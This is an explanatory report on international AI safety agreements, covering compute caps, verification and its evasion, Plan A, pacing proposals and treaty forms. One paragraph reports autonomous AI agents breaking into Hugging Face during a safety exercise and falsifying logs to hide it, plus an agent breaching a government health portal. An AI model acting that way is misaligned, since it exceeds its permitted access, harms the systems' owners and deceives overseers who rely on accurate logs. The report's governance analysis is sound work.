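# International agreements on AI safety: choosing their form, giving states reasons to comply, and verifying compliance without exposing secrets

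## What an AI safety agreement has to do

In an international agreement on AI safety, two or more states accept limits or duties concerning advanced artificial intelligence. Such agreements can range from a promise to call the other side after an accident to a near-universal treaty with inspectors. Governments have so far kept to modest commitments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which was still not operational in mid-November according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Researchers have drafted much more demanding agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Such a ban does little to reassure a rival that cannot tell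 whether the other side is complying, and most of the evidence is inside data centres whose owners have good reasons to keep outsiders out.

### How a frontier model is made, and what outsiders can see of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which start out random. In the long first stage of training, called pre-training, a program has the model predict how a passage of text continues, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it.

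All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that cost comes from AI chips, which are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers connect thousands of them in data centres.

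Chips and data centres are the parts of AI development that outsiders can hope to see. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so new advanced chips come from few suppliers. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building its size. But Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

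Without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating, as researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out. Model weights are even harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and an engineer can remember an algorithm and take it elsewhere. Most proposals therefore focus on controlling hardware, but this may be becoming less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, and a limit on pre-training would not cover either.

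### Why governments might want joint rules

A government can regulate companies on its own soil but not models trained abroad, and the harm from those models may cross borders. State-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, based on evidence from before December 2025.

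Milder failures have since crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity; Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A foreign government would have had reason to ask whether either incident was an accident or an attack, though neither was a loss of control in the experts' sense. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as threats for which Washington and Beijing should define shared protocols.

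A shared danger is not enough to make states restrain AI development, because each may fear losing ground to a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose an AI system would make weapons of mass destruction easier for terrorists to obtain unless its developers secured it properly. If one state takes the time to secure its version and a rival does not, terrorists can use the rival's, so the careful state has lost ground and gained little safety. The paper finds this fear in both the United States and China. A senior American legislator warned that over-aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China", while the Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security".

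A joint rule is meant to remove that penalty, though other ways are conceivable. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights, it could govern frontier AI by domestic law alone, at least in the short term. This would work only as long as the lead lasted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state that believes this has a strong reason to keep racing, which leaves the leader little room for caution.

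### The four parts of an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical mechanisms for checking. The institutions do two rather different jobs, however, and separating them gives four parts:

- the commitment, what each party promises to do or refrain from doing;
- the verification, gathering evidence on whether it keeps the promise;
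- the judgement, deciding what the evidence amounts to;
- the response, what the other parties then do.

Governments can make a commitment and go no further. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not settled which operations count as major. Such an agreement may still influence behaviour, but it gives neither side reason to relax its own preparations.

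A cap on training illustrates all four parts. Suppose two states promise not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold above which the rule applies. The state being checked is the prover, and the state or international body that checks it is the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state is both. Computer scientists use the same terms for a data-centre operator and its auditor, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), where the operator has to show that no undeclared workloads ran on its machines.

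The prover declares one data centre with 10,000 H100s. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training. A run at the threshold would then take about 69 million chip-hours, and the site has about 88 million available in a year. If the prover can show that it used 20 million of them on something else, too few remain for a violation within the year. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The amount the prover must account for depends on the assumed chip speed. If the chips can work twice as fast, a forbidden run needs only half the time, and the prover must account for about 53 million chip-hours instead of 20 million. The method would also miss a run that continues into the following year or is divided among several sites, unless the verifier adds the accounts together.

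The calculation also assumes that the prover has no undeclared chips or data centres. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how an early system for verifying nuclear non-proliferation focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Governments later strengthened the system, and Baker finds no known major failure in its strongest version.

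Now suppose that the prover's records cover only 15 million chip-hours. Perhaps a storage system failed, or an intelligence agency refuses to describe its work, or the missing hours went into a forbidden run. Someone must judge whether the gap is a breach, and negotiators can make that judgement easier by agreeing in advance how to treat a failure to explain missing records. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, states may presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and a treaty can define the refusal itself as a breach. How to respond to a breach is a separate decision, which verification researchers often leave open. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say that their analysis ends at detection.

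A check that finds no violation shows only that the prover followed the technical rule. As Baker and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that models below 10^26 FLOP are safe. An agreement that limits the wrong thing will fail however thoroughly compliance is checked.

### Openness that reassures and openness that exposes

The prover in this example could settle every doubt by opening its data centre, code and records to the other side. No great power would agree to that, for a reason that is not specific to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom make arms control deals, even though they could save the expense of arming by agreeing on the outcome they would reach anyway. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its good faith could always let its rival inspect.

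Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period the first state can invest in a new weapon at a cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it invests, the monitor detects this with probability τ. Write S for the value that the deal saves the two sides together, compared with what they would have if it collapsed, and G for what the first state would gain by having the weapon, again compared with collapse. With δ as the discount on future gains, a deal can hold the first state to its word only if

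δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating will come to light, either because the weapon appears or because the monitor catches the attempt earlier. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The faster a cheater can succeed, the more closely the monitor has to watch. In an invented example where S is 2, G is 5, and k and δ are left out, the monitor needs at least a 17% chance of detecting a secret programme that has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If the programme's chance of success is 20%, the monitor needs at least a 38% chance of detecting it.

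More openness can also do harm, because inspectors see other things besides the weapon. What they learn may help their own state in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of access that state would rather use this knowledge than keep the agreement. The level of τ must therefore be high enough to reassure the inspecting state but low enough to keep the inspected state safe. If the minimum needed for reassurance is above the maximum that is safe, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, even when the temptation to cheat was strong, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

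Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed the programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and some of the sites inspectors most wanted to see were palaces where he lived. American officials, who were supporting plots against him at the time, mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide. This is a problem for any rule that treats refusing an inspection as proof of guilt. A state may refuse because it is cheating or because the inspection endangers something else, and the two look the same from outside.

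Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from the shore, but they never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. States could convert civilian factories and call up conscripts too quickly for outside observers to detect, and Britain would not admit inspectors who might discover how low its stocks were. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows one way to allow inspections while protecting secrets. US negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept such visits at home. They settled for access to a single production plant and a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that some cheating might go undetected.

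These cases support the theory but don't show how widely it applies. Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety, and it is hard to say how many other negotiations failed for other reasons. The theory at first seems discouraging for AI. A limit is harder to monitor when the restricted activity is small, quick, easy to move or similar to civilian work, and monitoring is more dangerous when other secrets share the building. The same AI chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or plan a military operation, sometimes in one data centre. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but its argument leaves room for a narrower agreement on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, where a deal could hold even if the trade-off is not ideal. AI inspections also carry a risk that missile inspections did not, because an inspector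 who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not just knowledge of its weak points.

### Three tests for a check

Coe and Vaynman's two limits suggest what to ask of any proposed check, with some additions that AI makes necessary.

A check is reliable if it catches violations and rarely accuses compliant states. Their minimum level of monitoring addresses only whether violations are caught. Their model leaves out false accusations, but they note that more frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Even a low false alarm rate, the share of compliant cases that a check wrongly flags, matters when many cases are checked. A 1% rate applied to 10,000 lawful workloads a year would produce about 100 false accusations, each of which someone would have to resolve between governments that distrust each other.

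A check is narrow if it reveals only what the parties agreed to reveal. For the training cap, that might be whether training was over or under the threshold. The missile-plant sensor was narrow. A power meter that sent the verifier a reading every second might not be, because the readings could reveal when the prover starts a large project and how much spare capacity it has, even though they contain no code.

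A check is privacy-preserving if it keeps weights, algorithms, military work and users' data hidden throughout. This is a separate requirement from narrowness. If parties agreed to hand their weights to a joint inspectorate, the check would reveal only what they had agreed to reveal, but a rival could steal the weights from the inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral monitor that reports only whether states comply, but warn that a state could infiltrate it, as the CIA did with the inspection teams in Iraq. Their model counts only information that affects the balance of power between states. It leaves out AI companies, which may be just as unwilling to show competitors their methods, and the companies' customers, who have no part in negotiating the agreement.

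Some researchers think that cryptographic tools unavailable to missile inspectors can soften the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because they let an inspector check a fact about data without seeing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the inspector's information needs protection too. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and an inspected party that sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass without removing the capability.

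## Deciding what to limit

The parties' promises determine what a verifier has to look for. Promises can range from reporting accidents to stopping whole lines of research, and the more demanding ones are not always harder to check. A cap on training is a far greater sacrifice for a state than a promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons, but breaking the cap would leave much more evidence.

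### Reports, tests and human control

Under an incident-reporting rule, each state tells the others when an AI system has done serious harm or escaped its operators' control. This lowers the risk that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Outsiders can notice an incident with victims abroad, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and ask why no report came, but they are unlikely to notice one that stayed inside a company or ministry. Reporting costs little money, though a full report can embarrass its sender or reveal an unrepaired weakness.

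In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated six example agreements by how well states could verify them. They thought states could already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender could tolerate some misuse of that knowledge. They thought states could not yet verify a joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies in computation, but "maybe" could after five years of serious effort.

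A rule requiring testing before release addresses the danger that a developer releases a model without knowing that it can help someone build a pathogen or attack a power grid. Outsiders can read any published results and try the released product, but they can't easily tell whether the company tested the same model that it released, or which models it runs only in-house. A compliant developer loses some time and gives examiners access to an unreleased product. The rule also applies only after the model has been trained, when a thief can already copy its weights.

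Keeping military decisions under human control, as Trump and Xi have promised in general terms, should make a software error less likely to start or widen a war. But a drone looks the same from outside whether an officer approved its target or a program chose it, and its owner can change the program after inspectors leave. A state that keeps the promise may also react more slowly in battle than a rival that breaks it.

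Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, the rating for rules on computation in data centres went from "no" to "yes". They deliberately assumed a pessimistic case, in which developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. Data centres could still be checked in this case because states could install purpose-built verification hardware in them and set up a jointly inspected facility for computations that keep the data private.

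AI in weapons is hard to inspect because a weapon moves around, may be one of thousands, and can lose its value if an enemy examines it closely. Harack and colleagues attribute the difficulty to technical limits specific to such devices combined with political sensitivity, and they say the same applies to any mobile device that runs AI for sensitive purposes. Inspecting the data centres where an army trains its models would also be politically difficult, but inspectors would know where to go.

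### Choosing a compute threshold

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting training compute, which engineers can estimate in advance and which has generally grown along with capability. The danger of a new model lies in what it can do, and they would prefer to limit that directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict it before the model is trained. A numerical limit on compute also leaves less to argue about. The United States and the Soviet Union used a numerical limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

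Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose main concern is that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction. Their draft contains three thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, parties ban all training. The authors looked at the models of August 2025, chose a level below the one at which they expected danger, and left a margin for better algorithms. The result is slightly less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then close to the state of the art.
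- Above 10^23 FLOP, parties ban further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall these models, but they can stop large modifications.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, training needs permission and monitoring. A run of this size takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the line by accident.

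The authors call these numbers guesses, but their definitions are more careful. Training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two common forms of post-training, and a developer can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic.

Any fixed number becomes less strict with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If some ability takes C FLOP today, then after t years it takes about

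C × 3^(−t)

At this rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer with a cluster too small for inspectors to watch could then train a model in about a week that is as capable as those the draft now bans. A lawful run just below 10^24 FLOP would also match by then a run of 10^26 FLOP today, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. Finke (2026) therefore warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap will not pause AI development even if it is set below the amount of compute developers commonly use.

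Progress is less regular than the formula implies. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of average progress. The formula may also overstate progress for small runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales, so a saving measured on a huge run may not carry over to 16 chips. So nobody can predict with much precision when a given cap will stop working.

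The parties can respond by lowering the cap, but each reduction brings more harmless work and more chip owners under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that the search for hidden facilities would fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. The parties could also slow the research that makes the cap obsolete.

### A halt that includes research

Scher and colleagues would limit both training compute and unmonitored clusters. Their draft gives each party 120 days to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites. The two limits support each other because, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

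Owners can keep their chips and go on running existing models, but foreign inspectors have continuous access. A developer that wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must let officials examine all its code and data and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before the run starts. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

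Scher and colleagues believe their approach to verification would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, whereas Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today. They disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they have different requirements for verification. Scher and colleagues accept very intrusive inspection at first and would require chips to be switched off if inspectors can't tell what they are doing. Harack and colleagues want checks that secretive institutions could tolerate while their machines keep running.

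The limits cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, improved manufacturing of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

This research would be much harder for outsiders to detect than a large training run. Scher reports an earlier finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes more chips and is easier to notice. The relevant experts probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could also monitor them, for example through interviews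 and whistleblowers. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

A state that complies gives up a lot. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement, states would forgo useful AI, the US would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and sensitive information might leak. Governments would also gain powers over researchers and computers that an authoritarian could abuse. They answer that superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control, which they consider a greater danger to freedom.

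A more technical weakness in the draft is that it restricts training but leaves most use of existing models alone. That is enough only while those models can't do much AI research. In August 2025 the authors thought the models couldn't, and warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. By 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research when any agreement came into force.

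### Plan A and its audited pause

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would let AI advance much further before stopping it. Its *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, is a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The risks the plan addresses include loss of control and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

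*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) dates the two countries' deal to 2029, their pause in frontier development to 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the restart to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* also describes an earlier halt, in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and all new training stops while negotiators work out lasting rules.

Between the two stops, companies train and sell models in data centres that the other side audits. Both governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says that the two governments could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and that cheating with the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both figures come from the people who wrote the plan, who have an interest in showing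 that it would work.

An outsider could watch for new data centres and products above the ceiling. Auditors would see much more. But a ceiling on capability is harder to apply than a limit on FLOP, because both governments have to agree on what a test result means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute but contains no real procedure for making decisions. If one government thought it safe to raise the ceiling and the other did not, the plan could stall. A compliant state also has to admit foreign auditors, and the United States would have to accept parity even though it is currently ahead.

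Plan A treats research almost the opposite way from the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms, so that neither country could fall behind without knowing it. Publication would make research easier to observe, but would also give better methods to anyone with hidden chips, which ought to shorten the decade a cheater would need.

The deepest disagreement is over whether it is safe to build AI as capable as the best human experts. Plan A relies on such systems to do most of the research on making superintelligence safe, working in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. Scher and colleagues want the option of a halt lasting decades, and call reliance on automated safety research an irresponsible gamble because the first such systems may be uncontrollable or may fail to solve the problem.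 Astral Codex Ten favours finishing within a decade or two, because a deal that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably collapse. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

### Slowing down, or waiting for a danger sign

Others want to slow development without setting a date for stopping it. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, both took this position in 2026. According to a September report by the news agency ANI, Amodei proposes outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the other two.

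A slower pace would give researchers and governments more time to understand each new generation of models. Evaluators working inside a developer could observe a good deal about its pace, but a rival government would have to trust them or send its own. Pace also has no obvious unit. A government could measure it by training compute, test scores or the time between releases, but a developer might slow down on one measure while speeding up on another.

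The downside of slowing AI development depends heavily on whether rivals slow down too. Gan modelled a leading country with a rival six months behind that keeps racing. In the model, some domestic safety rules lowered the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raised the risk to the world, because they delayed the leader late in the race and let the rival catch up when both had very capable systems. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, so the result shows how slowing down alone could backfire, but not how likely this is.

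A conditional treaty would limit AI development only after an agreed danger sign appeared. The American think tank IFP has proposed a domestic policy of this kind for the automation of AI research. It would set thresholds for automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would be given incentives to move computing power and talent to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications.

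A treaty whose limits start only when an agreed sign of danger appears is easier to accept, because a state gives up almost nothing until then. But it is hard to choose a sign that both sides can see. Finke, discussing the similar problem of when parties should raise a cap, finds that conditions which track the real risk tend to be harder to verify. "AI does half of the research at a leading company" would describe the danger well, but a foreign government could hardly measure it. "A company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP" would be easier to establish, but might come too early or too late. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below the trigger on paper.

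Scher and colleagues argue against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. While governments wait, more chips spread around the world and states have time to build secret facilities. These objections are weaker if the treaty requires states to register chips and prepare inspections from the start, but those requirements make the treaty more demanding.

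### The case for light commitments, or none

Slowing AI can also harm people if it delays medicines or economic growth. For this reason, IFP warns governments not to take the decision lightly, though it wants them to be ready to slow some research. Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but concedes that blocking new technology has historically been among the worst bets a society can make. It adds that other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would still threaten people during a pause, and that AI might help against them. Some critics think no danger from AI is large enough to justify these losses. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

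Someone unsure about the danger can still prefer light measures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* collects steps that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive. They include giving governments more insight into what companies are doing and improving society's defences. The list leaves out measures that would systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much more restrictive, since it forbids training at a scale that dozens of models had already reached by 2025 without catastrophe.

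Sceptics also worry that enforcers could abuse their powers. An agency that licenses training runs could protect a few favoured companies from competition, and one that tracks researchers could be turned against dissidents. The low-regret list therefore excludes new regulatory bodies that someone is likely to misuse. Scher and colleagues concede the problem but think that limited powers and international oversight would reduce it.

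Societies usually manage dangerous technologies by adapting to them, with better locks, vaccines and laws. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because attackers may get new tools before defenders have used them, and some weapons may have no affordable defence. Their argument is plausible for biological weapons but weaker as a reason to halt all frontier training, because it depends on at least one disaster being too fast and too large to recover from, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

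Supporters of light and heavy commitments can agree to fund research on verification, which is on the low-regret list. Without that research, states are unlikely to get the data-centre checks that Harack and colleagues think possible within five years. The table below shows what outsiders could see under each commitment and what they would miss.

| Commitment | What an outsider could observe | What remains hidden without cooperation |
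|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Harm that reaches other countries; late or missing reports | Incidents inside a company or ministry |
| Testing before release | Published results; the behaviour of the released model | Whether the developer tested the same model; models used only in-house |
| Human control of military decisions | Published doctrine; some military exercises | Whether a person made a given decision; later changes to software |
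| Cap on training compute | Chip sales; large data centres and their power use | What the chips calculate; runs divided among small sites |
| Pause in capability | The same physical signs; new products above the ceiling | Stronger models kept in-house; gains from better algorithms |
| Limits on research | Publications and hiring; some large experiments | Ideas; experiments on a handful of chips; research done by copied AI systems |

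## Choosing the parties and the legal form

Two governments can agree on their own to warn each other of accidents. A cap on training needs wider support, because a developer trying to escape it can look for chips in a third country. Each state that joins brings more of the world's chips under the rules, but it can also hold up the talks.

### Two states, a club or nearly everyone

The United States and China are the obvious pair to start with. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. The two also have most of the hardware. In a 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had roughly 75% of the computing performance and China had 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines.

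Two governments can also move fast. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials during a weekend of talks in September 2026, and the White House announced the channel less than a week later (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Talks between two states can still fail over how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, though the two sides also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed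 later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

The same article describes a hypothetical AI agreement in which both countries declare large training runs in advance. Even this agreement would depend on the cooperation of other states that host chips or sell cloud computing, since a developer could otherwise rent machines abroad without declaring the training run.

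A small club could control the supply of new chips, because so few countries make the necessary equipment. ASML's lithography machines, for example, depend on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a "hardwired pause" proposed by a group of researchers. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only chips that run approved ones. Governments would gradually retire the old chips. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

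A club of suppliers that excluded China would have less control. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, but China is trying to catch up, and a pause imposed from outside would give it another reason to hurry. The club would also have no control over chips China already owns.

Countries without frontier developers could form a different kind of club, based on their value as customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which states such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU would open their combined markets only to companies that test models before release and admit independent auditors. This could influence companies that want to sell abroad, but it would do little about models that a company uses only in-house or builds for an army. These countries also have limited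 computing resources. On Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the computing performance.

Twenty states and the EU, among them Germany, South Africa, Canada and Singapore, have already called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to the Indian Express.

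A near-universal agreement leaves a developer few places to move to avoid the rules, and it gives a voice to countries that have no AI industry but would suffer from an accident. Its main drawback is that it takes a long time to negotiate. The UN first convened a group of government experts on cyber security in 2004, and it took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The next group deadlocked. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, which both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. AI capabilities change every few months, so a rule that took as long to negotiate would probably be obsolete by the time it was adopted.

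The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) went faster because the two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, did much of the drafting. They submitted identical texts in August 1967, other states won some changes, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. An AI agreement could also begin with two states and admit others later, though latecomers may resent rules they had little part in writing. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three possible systems for AI, based on non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible.

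### Declarations, memoranda, treaties and national laws

Governments can write the same promise in several legal forms. In a political declaration, they announce what they intend to do but take on no legal duty. A memorandum of understanding is usually more practical, and ministries or armed forces can often sign one without a parliament's approval. A treaty creates duties under international law. States can also pass matching laws at home without a common legal text.

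A treaty is the hardest legal form to conclude, especially for the United States, where two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. If every senator voted, a treaty supported by all the Democrats would still need 11 other votes, as well as a president willing to submit it. Congress can pass an ordinary law over the president's veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, but it cannot conclude a treaty without him.

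An American president can make an executive agreement or sign a declaration without the Senate's consent, but a successor can drop either just as easily. Treaties are more durable but not permanent. The 1987 missile treaty described earlier ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave other governments some time to prepare.

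One advantage of matching national laws over any treaty is that each state can enforce its own law with its own courts and police. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. China already reviews AI systems before release to control their content, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* argues that China could easily adapt this system to safety. The two governments could in principle adopt the same threshold and the same tests without signing anything.

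But a foreign government would have no right to see the evidence, and either side could change its law alone. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, and the next president revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the American order and the European law both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

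*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers must submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt a project if the risks were unacceptable. States would have to give their institutes this power by law and accept that foreign institutes would have a say in halting a domestic company's work.

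Whatever form the parties choose, they will need to revise the agreement's thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a final treaty might leave thresholds and similar details to separate documents. The NPT is a precedent, because each country settled the details of inspection in its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

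The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of controlled chemicals in an annex, which the parties can change by a simplified procedure. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall by a factor of about 12 in 27 months. Parties to an AI treaty would need a faster procedure, or a rule that lowers the compute cap automatically unless they vote to stop it.

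### What existing agreements oblige states to do

RPC's *AI Regulation Globally* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's AI treaty the main legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments or companies use AI. They must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

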